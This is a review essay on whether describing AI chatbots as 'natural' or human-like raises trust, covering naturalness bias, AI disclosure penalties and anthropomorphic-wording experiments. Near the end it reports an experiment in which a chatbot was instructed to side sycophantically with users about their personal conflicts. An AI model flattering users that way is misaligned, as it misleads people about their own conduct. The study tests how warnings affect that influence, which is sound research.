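Mac computers have a "natural scrolling" setting, which Apple defines as moving the contents of a window in the same direction as your fingers. SlashGear's *How To Change Scroll Direction On A Mac (Trackpad And Mouse)* says Apple chose this direction in 2011 and warns that people used to Windows may feel they are scrolling the wrong way. A year earlier, Norman had described the opposite direction as customary. Hansen and Dalsgaard found it ironic that Apple supplied a tutorial to demonstrate natural scrolling. Tom's Guide's *How to scroll on a Mac* calls the setting counterintuitive at first, though many people soon get used to it.

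Still, Apple had some basis for calling its scrolling setting "natural". *Response-Effect Compatibility Defines the Natural Scrolling Direction* reports experiments on computers without touchscreens in which people performed best when they scrolled in the direction that the content moved. Apple's setting was easy in this respect but unfamiliar, so even "natural to use" can mean either easy or familiar, and the two do not always coincide.

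A command line, where the user types instructions instead of clicking on icons, is familiar only to people who have learned to use it. A beginner can do almost nothing with it, and a company would be unlikely to advertise it as natural. But someone who has used one for 20 years may type commands with little thought. This ease comes from practice and doesn't show that the interface is safe, since an expert can still easily delete the wrong folder.

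A synthetic voice can sound human even though its origin is artificial. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 people's voices from about four minutes of recordings each and found that the clones can sound as real as human voices. In another study, described in the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?*, listeners correctly identified 86% of human voices but only 55% of AI voices, which is not much better than guessing.

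To get cloned voices like these, Lavan and colleagues regenerated recordings with audible faults, filtered out background noise, trimmed silences, deleted breaths and evened out the volume. They cleaned up the human recordings in the same way to keep the comparison fair. They distinguish between whether a human produced a voice and whether it sounds real, since a clone can sound real even though no human produced it.

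Chatbot developers also work on conversational style. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test for personalised chatbots, scores replies from 1 to 5 on conversational naturalness, with top marks for warm, flowing replies and lower marks for those that read like a checklist or an encyclopedia. Each such improvement is another human intervention, so making a chatbot more human-like makes it, if anything, less natural in origin. The further loss on Scott and Rozin's scale would probably be tiny, because even the plainest chatbot would start near the bottom.

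A natural manner can also hide a rigid program. In *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), people described their daily routines to an AI voice agent, and naturalness was the most frequent theme in their comments. But the agent pursued its list of goals so narrowly that some participants got stuck in repetitive exchanges and wanted to end the conversation early.

A company might also call its chatbot brain-inspired because it uses an artificial neural network, a type of program loosely modelled on networks of nerve cells. The phrase describes where the designers got an idea, and the chatbot is still artificial. A buyer can't infer from the phrase that the chatbot is easy to use or talks like a person, since the same kind of program can filter spam. But the phrase associates the product with both nature and the human mind, and a buyer might like the product better for that without believing it is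 natural.

### The equivocation objection

Equivocation is the mistake of using a word in two senses as though it had only one. For example, someone might reason that natural things are safe, this chatbot is natural, and so it is safe. "Natural" describes where things come from in the first premise and how the chatbot converses in the second, so the conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true.

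The case for a naturalness heuristic in AI can go wrong in the same way, if it assumes that the same shortcut applies to drugs and chatbots because the drug studies and OpenAI's advertising both use the word "natural". The drug studies varied the origin of the ingredients. They did not make any drug easier to take or more like a person, so they provide no evidence about what happens when a chatbot is easier to use or more human-like.

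People often confuse two senses of a word, so someone who hears a natural-sounding voice could start to think of it as wholesome without noticing that the meaning of "natural" has changed. The psychological claim could therefore be true even if the reasoning it describes is bad. But given this objection, we can't assume that the consumer findings apply to interfaces.

People ordinarily judge how natural a product is by how much humans have intervened in it, and almost everything about a chatbot is the work of people, including much of the text it learned from. This seriously weakens the idea that users put chatbots in the same category as herbal remedies such as kava. To do so, they would have to be badly mistaken about what a chatbot is, or use a different concept of "natural" for software.

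### Good associations without a shared category

The best reply drops the claim that "natural" interfaces and natural products share a category. A paint called "Meadow" may sell better than one called "Green 14", though no buyer thinks it came from a meadow. Similarly, calling a chatbot "natural" might make people like it more, and perhaps trust it more, even when they know exactly what it is.

A Chinese-language review by Zhang and Yu (2023), *自然性偏好的概念、表现及成因* ("The concept, manifestations and causes of naturalness preference"), offers some indirect support for this. It finds that people prefer the natural not only in products but also in environments and in talent, where they admire inborn ability. However, unlike a chatbot, untouched forests, plant remedies and inborn talent all involve something that people did not have to make or work for. Zhang and Yu leave the question of how this preference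 affects acceptance of new technology to future research.

Voices are a closer comparison. Listeners quoted in *The Human Takes It All*, a study of older synthetic voices, said a human voice had natural intonation and sounded honest, and called synthetic ones "unnatural" and "too smooth, not honest". These listeners connected naturalness with a kind of trustworthiness, but the natural voice was also the human one, so they may have found a person more honest than a machine.

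One of Scott and Rozin's experiments gives a reason for caution. Their 193 participants had much worse associations with "additive" than with "fortified" or "supplemented", but those who read about orange juice "with a pulp additive" did not rate it less natural than those who read about "pulp-fortified" juice. If anything, they rated it more natural. Scott and Rozin suggest that "additive" usually makes people think of preservatives, and "fortified" of vitamins, but that the choice of word stops mattering once people know the ingredient is pulp.

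If "natural" works similarly, it should influence people more in a vague slogan than in an advertisement that explains that users can interrupt the chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment measured how natural people thought a food was, not how much they trusted it, and did not vary the word "natural".

To support the reply, researchers would need to keep a chatbot and its answers the same and change only the description. One group could read that it offers "natural conversation", another "spoken conversation" and a third "smooth conversation". If "natural" produced more trust than "spoken" but no more than "smooth", the effect would come from the word's pleasantness rather than its link to nature. If "natural" produced more trust than both, and especially among people who score highly on the Naturalness Preference Scale, the reply would have much stronger support.

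The researchers could also tell some participants that "natural" here means only that they can interrupt. If the effect persisted, that would be good evidence that the word's associations cause it, since those participants would know what the word meant. If the effect disappeared, the reason would be unclear. The explanation might have corrected a misunderstanding, or it might have weakened the word's associations by giving participants something specific to think about, as seems to have happened with the pulp.

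The researchers would also have to plant some wrong answers to detect over-reliance, and they would need a large sample. The word "natural" had only a small effect on lay people's safety ratings even for drugs, where it accurately described the ingredients. Its effect would probably be smaller for an interface, where it doesn't describe the product's origin, and a study of a few dozen people could easily miss it.

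## Whether people see AI as artificial and mark it down

People who talk to a chatbot usually know that it is artificial, since the technology is called artificial intelligence. If they applied the naturalness heuristic to it, the simplest prediction is that they would trust it less, just as lay people rated a synthetic drug less safe than a natural one. Anyone who thinks the heuristic causes over-trust has to explain why it would instead make people trust chatbots more.

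Psychologists have done many experiments on how people react to learning that AI made something. They usually show everyone the same poem or picture but tell only some people that AI made it. If those people rate it lower, the drop is called an AI disclosure penalty.

### Stories, poems and pictures

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. In the first, Americans each read one of six poems by ChatGPT. Some were told that ChatGPT wrote it, and others that "a poet" did. People consistently gave lower ratings to writing they thought came from AI. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% across the experiments, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

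Raj and colleagues tried many ways of changing the size of the penalty. They varied whether a text was in the first or third person, whether its characters were people, animals or robots, and whether participants were judging its artistry or its coherence. Some participants first read an article about the impressive abilities of AI. None of this made a consistent difference. The last experiment used prize-winning short stories by human writers, and participants still marked them down if they thought AI had written them. The penalty was almost identical if participants thought a person had written the story with AI's help. These experiments ended in June 2024, and reactions may have changed as AI writing has become more common.

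The penalty for visual art varies more. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found a small negative effect on viewers' sensory impressions and emotional responses, and a moderate one on judgments about knowledge and meaning. The effects depended on viewers' ages and the style of the art. They also differed so much between studies that De Rooij doubts the bias is built into how people experience art. De Rooij told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies.

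An AI label can lower people's ratings of a story without changing how they treat it. Abel, a researcher at Bowdoin College, asked 654 people to assess a short story labelled either "human" or "AI". The AI label lowered their assessments, but they spent just as long reading the story and were just as willing to pay or work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. In the one experiment where Raj and colleagues let people give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, the AI label did not significantly affect that choice either.

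The penalty also seems to depend more on what people believe about a work than on what they can see in it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60%, only slightly better than chance. Respondents said their favourite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people said the same pictures were human-made 54.6% of the time. Even among those with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.

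Chen and colleagues could not tell whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or assume a person made it because they enjoy it. Xiong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, found a similar pattern in China. Students rated AI artworks about as creative as human ones, or more so, but marked works down when they guessed or knew that AI had made them.

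### Human-made and natural

All these experiments compare AI with people, whereas the drug studies compared drugs from laboratories with drugs from nature. This makes the penalty hard to explain as a naturalness bias. People call a food natural when nobody has interfered with it, so someone who prefers natural food wants less human involvement. Someone who prefers a human poem to an AI one wants more, since a human poem is entirely a person's work.

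Zhang and Yu count a liking for handmade goods as part of the preference for natural things. On that broader definition, the AI penalty could be related to naturalness bias, but research suggests that people like handmade goods for a different reason. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, review studies in which people found handmade products more attractive than machine-made ones and preferred them even when they worked less well. The preference for human work is strongest for products with symbolic value, such as those that express something about their owner. People seem to feel that the maker's character, or even love, has passed into the object, which is rarely why they buy a natural product such as kava.

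Creators feel something similar about their own work. In three experiments with 651 participants, Carson and colleagues found that creative work people had done with AI felt less authentic to them than work they had done alone. Even after allowing for differences in effort and quality, the researchers linked this to participants' sense that the AI-assisted work contained less of their love.

Raj and colleagues also favour authenticity as the explanation for the penalty. Whenever they measured how authentic the writing seemed, the AI label lowered that rating, and the penalty was no longer significant once they accounted for this. Perceived effort and humanness explained the penalty in some experiments, but a sense that AI threatens human identity did not explain it in either of the two that tested this. However, participants gave all these ratings in the same session, so those who disliked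 the idea of an AI story may have marked it down on everything. The researchers did not test naturalness as an explanation, so they cannot rule it out.

Some people also care about human uniqueness. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants felt less awe at a painting labelled "AI-made", but only if they believed strongly that creativity is uniquely human. Someone can believe this without preferring natural things in general, such as food without additives. If a naturalness bias caused the penalty, the people who score highest on the Naturalness Preference Scale should penalise AI most. Until someone finds that, authenticity and human uniqueness are better explanations.

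### How unnatural AI seems

A more direct approach is to ask people whether AI is unnatural. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, which surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each participant considered 12 of them and ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each one was, from 1 to 7.

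Almost all respondents (97%) called a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural, and 62% said the same of letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Only 19% thought it unnatural to thank an AI assistant. People therefore do not seem to regard everything involving AI as unnatural just because AI is artificial.

Participants may not have been thinking about origins when they called something unnatural. For example, 65% said it was unnatural for a business to require its employees to be courteous to AI systems, although this requirement doesn't make the systems any more artificial. They probably meant something like "weird" or "not how people should behave". The word has a different meaning in the food studies, so these answers are weaker evidence of naturalness bias than they first appear.

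Whatever participants meant by unnaturalness, it predicted lower acceptability even after the researchers controlled for the other four descriptions. All five descriptions together accounted for 91.4% of the variation in acceptability across the 100 items, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

If people applied the naturalness heuristic to AI, they should see the more unnatural uses as riskier and less beneficial. Across the 100 items, the correlation between unnaturalness and perceived risk was only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in perceived risk. Apparently, people can find a use of AI very unnatural without thinking it dangerous. The correlation with perceived benefit was much stronger, at −0.62. People may infer that an unnatural use is not good, but they may also call a use unnatural because they can't see the point of it.

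People with more experience of a particular use of AI tended to find it less unnatural and more acceptable. They may have got used to it, or they may have tried it because it never bothered them. If they got used to it, any tendency to mark AI down as unnatural should fade as people spend more time with chatbots, whether or not the chatbots are designed to seem human.

### "AI" in product descriptions

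The words "artificial intelligence" can put buyers off. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that read that version was less likely to want the television. The researchers found the same for eight kinds of product and service, and the effect was stronger for purchases that people consider risky, such as medical devices. They concluded that mentioning AI lowers emotional trust, which makes people less willing to buy.

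Gursoy explains buyers' reaction by their fear of AI, though they might have been reacting to the word "artificial". He told Fortune (2024) that much of the anxiety comes from a threat to people's identity, such as the fear of losing their jobs. In Washington State University's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, he says that people fear AI because they see it as intelligent and think it might outpace them. He advises companies to write "high-tech" or "advanced technology" instead of "AI". A high-tech television is just as artificial as one with AI, so this advice would probably not work if artificiality were the problem.

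Mentioning AI does not always hurt a product. *When design meets AI* (Li, Rui and colleagues, 2025) compared products supposedly designed by humans with products supposedly designed by AI. Across six experiments with 1,418 participants, people preferred human designs for nostalgic products and AI designs for innovative ones. A general dislike of artificial things would not predict the preference for AI designs. The researchers argue that people easily connect AI with innovation because they associate AI with competence and humans with warmth.

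A label that AI has generated is different from one that mentions AI. Sigurdsson, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested fictitious sustainability labels for wine in *Putting an artificial intelligence‐generated label on it comes naturally*. In three experiments, AI-generated labels made people as willing to buy the wine as labels from accredited organisations did. People were responding to a claim about farming, so the result is useful evidence about fake environmental claims but does not show that buyers like AI.

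### Liking a poem and trusting an answer

Someone who finds AI poetry hollow may still believe a chatbot about train times. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that trust in AI has more than one form and varies between systems, people and contexts. To understand over-trust, we need to know how people respond to AI when they want information from it.

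Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins come closer to this in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. They showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, attributed to someone called JT. They then told participants that JT had written it alone, had used AI to help, or had left the writing entirely to AI. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness and how likely they were to use the information when forming their own opinion, both from 1 to 7.

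| Who wrote the text | Trust in JT: email | Trust in JT: post | Use of information: email | Use of information: post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 | 5.20 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 | 5.46 | 4.74 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.30 |

People trusted JT much less when AI had done all the writing, and they were less willing to use the information. When AI had only helped with a work email, the difference in trust was too small to be significant. But the text gave JT's opinion, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether someone who left the writing to a machine really held that opinion. This doubt does not arise when a person asks a chatbot a factual question, because there is no human author whose sincerity could be questioned.

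Participants were not very aware of the penalty. When asked how a disclosure of AI help would change their view of a text, they gave an average of 4.17 on a scale where 4 meant no effect, so if anything they expected to see the text slightly more positively. They also thought disclosure was important, rating its importance 5.40 out of 7.

Results for news and political messages are mixed. Sahebi and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels made people think headlines were less accurate, even when the headlines were true and written by humans. Readers assumed that no human had checked the headlines, so their concern was about reliability, which is sensible if the assumption is correct. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.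 Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert, even though most participants believed the label.

For some tasks, people prefer AI. Sahebi and colleagues review evidence that people are more negative about AI when a task needs warmth or the stakes are high, and more positive when the task is technical or mechanical. For numerical predictions, people sometimes favour an algorithm's advice over a person's, perhaps because of the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is accurate and unbiased. A user who asks a chatbot to check a calculation may therefore not mark it down for being artificial.

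### Could human-like design remove the penalty?

The disclosure penalty seems to contradict the idea that people over-trust human-like chatbots, but it also suggests how human-like design could raise trust. If people mark AI down when they think of it as artificial, a warm voice and a first name might lead them to think of it that way less often. Users would still know that the chatbot was artificial, but they would trust it more because they no longer marked it down for this.

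*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar that offer some support for this. In the first, 647 Americans read an email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job application from a nanny, and rated the sender. Those told that a chatbot had written the email rated the sender much lower than those told that the sender had written it. A third group, told nothing about the author, gave ratings as high as the second group's, because people assumed that a human had written the email.

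A fourth group was told that the email might or might not be AI-generated, and their ratings were much closer to those for human writing than to those for AI writing. A second experiment with 654 people, seven months later, had the same result. Even heavy users of AI were no more likely to suspect that AI was involved. People apparently mark writing down only when they know, or strongly suspect, that AI was involved.

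But the readers who applied no penalty did not know that AI was involved, while a chatbot's users do. A human-like design could remove these users' penalty only by distracting them from what they already know. Raj and colleagues came closest to testing this. In five of their experiments, some participants read a description that humanised the AI author, for example by giving it a name and gender. Later versions added a picture and more human language. The description made no significant difference to the penalty in four experiments and increased it in one.

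These results count against the hypothesis, though not decisively. Participants read a story instead of having a conversation, and they had just been told that its author was "an advanced AI model". A user in the middle of a long, friendly voice call may be much less conscious of dealing with a machine. The human author also got a humanising description, so the descriptions could have improved the ratings of both authors without closing the gap between them, which is what the experiments tested.

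If human-like design removes a penalty, users' trust may become better calibrated, because those who dislike AI may have trusted the chatbot too little before. But the penalty may instead have been offsetting a tendency to trust the chatbot too much, in which case removing it would produce over-trust.

To test whether naturalness itself raises trust or only removes a penalty for being AI, researchers could give people the same answers through a plain chatbot, a human-like chatbot and a person. If human-like design only removes a penalty, people should trust the human-like chatbot no more than the person, and reminding them that it is AI should lower their trust again. The design should also have little effect on tasks such as arithmetic, where people don't object to AI. If it raised trust as much for arithmetic as for other tasks, or raised it above trust in the person, removing a penalty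 would not explain the increase.

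## Whether describing AI in human terms raises trust

A label changes what a shopper reads about a remedy without changing the remedy itself. The closest equivalent for AI is an experiment that changes only the words people read about a system. Nobody appears to have published one that tests whether calling a chatbot "natural" or "intuitive" affects trust or reliance. Companies may have compared advertisements privately, but without public results, any answer about the naturalness heuristic in AI has to rely on studies of other words.

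*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that few studies have tested how descriptions of AI affect trust. Most compare a human-like description, in which a system "thinks" or "decides", with a plainer one. They can show whether human-like wording raises trust, which is part of the third premise, but not whether the word "natural" would do the same. The effects could differ because most people find "natural" a pleasant word, while a machine that "thinks" may strike some people as clever and others as creepy.

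### Sixteen imaginary products

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between imaginary AI products. In each of eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two drones, one product had a human-like description and the other a plain one, both under 80 words. The human-like descriptions used words for thinking ("know"), acting independently ("choose"), biology ("neurons") and communicating ("tell").

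For each pair of products, participants saw one in its human-like version and the other in its plain version, assigned at random. Some said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, some said which would give its users better output, and some answered both.

Overall, the human-like descriptions made almost no difference. When thinking of their own use, people chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. When thinking of output, they chose the human-like description 2,529 times and the plain one 2,439 times. Both splits are about 51 to 49, and neither differs significantly from an even split. On the first question, a human-like description raised a product's chance of being chosen by about two percentage points. If the choices are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about one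 point to a rise of about five.

By comparison, 84% of Meier and colleagues' students chose the "natural" performance drink. Forced choices magnify slight preferences, so the 51 to 49 split in Inie and colleagues' study suggests a very weak one. But the drinks differed only in their labels, while Inie and colleagues' products differed in what they did, and many participants chose on that basis. One wrote that they "would trust AI more to transport goods than people".

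An average near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. When people thought about using the personal assistants themselves, they chose the human-like descriptions over the plain ones 348 times to 276 (56%). This preference appeared in both of the paper's studies, although the first used words for thinking and the second used words for acting. It remains statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight pairs, but not after correcting for testing them on both questions. For the drones, people preferred the plain descriptions in the first study but were evenly split in the second.

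Personal assistants are the products most like chatbots, so this result is the study's best evidence that human-like wording raises trust. But people split 316 to 305 on which assistant would give better output. The wording may have made an assistant more appealing without making it seem more accurate.

The two descriptions of Cameron, an assistant that handles email, also differed in whether they mentioned AI. The human-like version said Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence", while the plain one said "powered by automatic pattern matching". One participant who chose the plain version wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was AI. The words "artificial intelligence" can put people off, so they may have reduced the benefit of human-like wording for other products, but the human-like Cameron still did better than the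 plain one.

### Longer texts about AI

An 80-word pitch may be too short to change anyone's mind. Hou and colleagues gave people seven or eight pages of news articles, press releases and white papers. The texts were about either large language models, which power chatbots, or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited each set of texts into a version that described the AI in human terms and a plain version with the same content. For example, the first version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

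Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare the change in the two groups on 13 outcomes. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence for no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was how AI will compare with human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that outcome.

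To check that reading could change people's views at all, the researchers gave another 97 participants articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change). They also lost confidence in safety testing, though the questions about testing differed before and after reading, which may explain some of the drop.

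This check makes the lack of effect more convincing for some outcomes than for others. Human-like wording did not change opinions of AI's effect on society, even though those opinions can clearly change. But views on whether AI will replace human workers stayed nearly the same even after people read the alarming articles, so the choice between "think" and "mechanisms" was unlikely to change them, whatever its effect on trust.

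None of the 13 outcomes measured trust in a particular product. The closest was whether people would prefer an AI system to a human doctor in the future, and the evidence favoured no effect on that preference. But someone could keep the same opinion about AI doctors and still be quicker to believe a chatbot described as "understanding" their symptoms.

*The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in particular uses of AI. In the study, 280 Italians each read a "human-centred" text, a technical text or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu, then rated AI systems for healthcare, insurance and personal relationships. The texts made no significant difference to trust (*p* = 0.20), but the area of use made a very large difference. People trusted AI most for insurance and least for relationships.

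The result is weaker evidence about human-like wording than the label "human-centred" suggests, because that text was a history of AI's development and did not describe in human terms the systems that participants later rated. The technical text was also harder to understand and less interesting, so the two texts differed in more than their framing.

### Words that do change opinions

A single term can make a large difference. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022), 397 people each rated one of ten terms for computer systems on properties such as complexity and human-likeness. Another 622 people read about a decision at work and rated how much they trusted the decision-maker, which was either a human manager or a system under one of six names. The decision-maker either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated call-centre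 staff from recordings of their calls.

| Term | Human-likeness (1–5) | Trust to evaluate staff (1–7) | Trust to assign jobs (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |

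"Artificial intelligence" was rated the most human-like of the terms, though its average was below the middle of the scale. It was also the least trusted to evaluate staff. The gap between it and "sophisticated statistical model" was 1.19 points, or about one standard deviation (*d* ≈ 1.0), which is a large effect for a change of name.

The names differ in many ways besides human-likeness, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the third premise, even though the most human-like name earned the least trust. The next least trusted was "computer program", which people found the least human-like of the six. The statistical model was also described as "sophisticated", a compliment that may have raised trust in it. Even so, it went from most trusted for evaluating staff to least trusted for assigning jobs. People may have been judging whether each kind of system suited the task.

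The first group also judged whether the system could do 13 tasks, such as reading X-rays, better or worse than a human. The system's name made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led participants to think of every term simply as "not a human".

Other experiments changed how human a system seemed without showing that people trusted it more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) showed 470 people either a short video that portrayed language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. Words and pictures can therefore increase anthropomorphism, but someone who thinks a chatbot has intentions may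 trust it less for that reason.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked about driver-assistance systems. Reading about "trustworthy" AI made people more inclined to say that such systems care about our well-being, but it did not change their views of the systems' competence, their intention to use them, or their overall acceptance. The "trustworthy" guidelines mentioned that AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had just read.

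*People trust human nurses more than AI*, published by PsyPost, reports an experiment in which people trusted an "AI nurse" no more than a general-purpose chatbot, even though the job title suggests both a caring person and medical expertise.

Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports the best evidence that a description can change how people see a chatbot they use. In an experiment, researchers told each participant that a mental health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Everyone then used the same chatbot. Most of those who expected it to care said afterwards that it did, but only 24% of those who expected manipulation found it malicious. Guidi and colleagues cite research on such expectations as evidence that they also affect how trustworthy and effective an AI seems.

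This effect persisted after participants talked with the chatbot, so a description can still matter once people can judge for themselves. However, the participants had been told something specific about the chatbot's motives, which would be important if true. An advertisement for "natural conversation" makes no such claim, so its effect would be more like that of the difference between "think" and "mechanisms" in Hou and colleagues' texts, unless people read more into "natural" than it means.

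### What the null results can show

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that wording has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. A common rule of thumb gives the smallest difference between two groups that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference usually detected (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, trust by name | 40–48 | 0.6 |
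| Guidi and colleagues | about 93 | 0.4 |
| Dorsch and Deroy | about 239 | 0.26 |
| Hou and colleagues, both technologies | about 359 | 0.2 |

These approximate figures show that Guidi and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect, while Hou and colleagues could have missed only a small one. The table also gives reason to be cautious about the large effect Langer and colleagues found. Only large differences reach significance when groups are small, so the significant differences in small studies tend to be overestimates. The true gap between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" could plausibly be half as big.

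Even the best of these experiments might be too small to detect an effect of the word "natural". If the word changed trust in a chatbot by 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to detect it. An effect this small would hardly matter to any one user, but Hou and colleagues note that small effects can matter when a message reaches a very large population.

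Each of these experiments also took place in a single session, whereas people may see a company's slogan hundreds of times. Repetition could strengthen the word's associations or make people stop noticing the word, and meanwhile they would learn from experience how good the chatbot's answers are. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter most when people know nothing else about a system. If so, telling people that a system is right in 95% of cases should weaken the effect of its name.

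The products in Inie and colleagues' study were also mostly imaginary. Participants could not see an assistant's answers or lose money by following them, so they were reporting first impressions. People might choose which chatbot to try first based on such impressions, but these are a much weaker guide to whether, six months later, they will check its answer about a drug interaction.

### From stated trust to missed errors

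Most of these studies asked people for their opinions but never gave them a wrong answer to accept or reject. Wording could change those opinions without changing which answers people accept. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with wording meant to lower trust. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label above the chat. Others saw a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do.

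Plainly stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings slightly lowered trust in its performance (by 0.11 standard deviations) and in its morals (by 0.16 to 0.18). Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, almost as much as it reduced trust in the chatbot's performance. Only one of these reductions was significant, but that does not show that they differ. The evidence for a gap between trust and influence is stronger for making amends, where the same warning had an effect close to zero (−0.01), though the researchers measured what people said they should do, not what they did.

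In a study of 508 people by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly change how trustworthy people rated it. People's existing attitudes mattered more. If explicit warnings about a chatbot's faults have so little effect, a vague compliment such as "natural" probably has little effect too, although people may resist warnings more than compliments.

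PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes people revealing more to a chatbot when it was introduced as a person. But that introduction is false, whereas describing an AI in human terms leaves users aware that it is an AI. People can also reveal a secret to a chatbot without believing its answers.

Only one of these experiments counted the errors people missed. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes how managers reviewed work attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The label made hardly any difference for most managers. But about 23% worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, and in this group, calling the AI an employee reduced error detection by about 16%.

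Higher trust may not be why the human-like description appeared to cause over-reliance. According to MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, the same managers relied more on additional reviews by other people, which would be odd if they trusted the work. They also shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. Managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. If seeming human were enough to make them less careful, they would have checked that work least.

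A more likely explanation is that people can blame an AI "employee" for its mistakes, but have to take the blame themselves when they use a tool that makes them. Blame would matter less to someone asking a chatbot about their own medicines, since they would suffer the consequences of a mistake themselves. The finding also comes from a minority of the managers in an experiment that had little effect on the rest, so it needs to be replicated in organisations that include AI on their organisation charts.

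## Whether human-like chatbots are trusted more than they deserve

People may read a company's description of a chatbot once, but they encounter its manner in every reply. Experiments that change the manner are therefore a better test of whether human-like design raises trust than experiments that change only the description. Some experiments that change the manner can also show whether people accept more wrong answers from a friendlier chatbot.

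### Why a human manner might raise trust

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people treat computers as social actors. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, describe this as attributing human characteristics to a computer while interacting with it. For example, a user might soften their criticism of a chatbot's draft, even if they don't believe it has feelings.

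People who respond to a chatbot socially may also judge it as they would a person, taking warmth as a sign of good intentions and a professional manner as a sign of ability. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* distinguishes affective trust, which comes from a sense that someone cares, from cognitive trust, which is confidence in their competence. Cognitive trust probably matters more for over-reliance, since a kind friend can still be wrong about a drug interaction. Human-like design doesn't necessarily increase both kinds of trust. A financial adviser who chats and jokes may seem kinder but less competent than a formal one.

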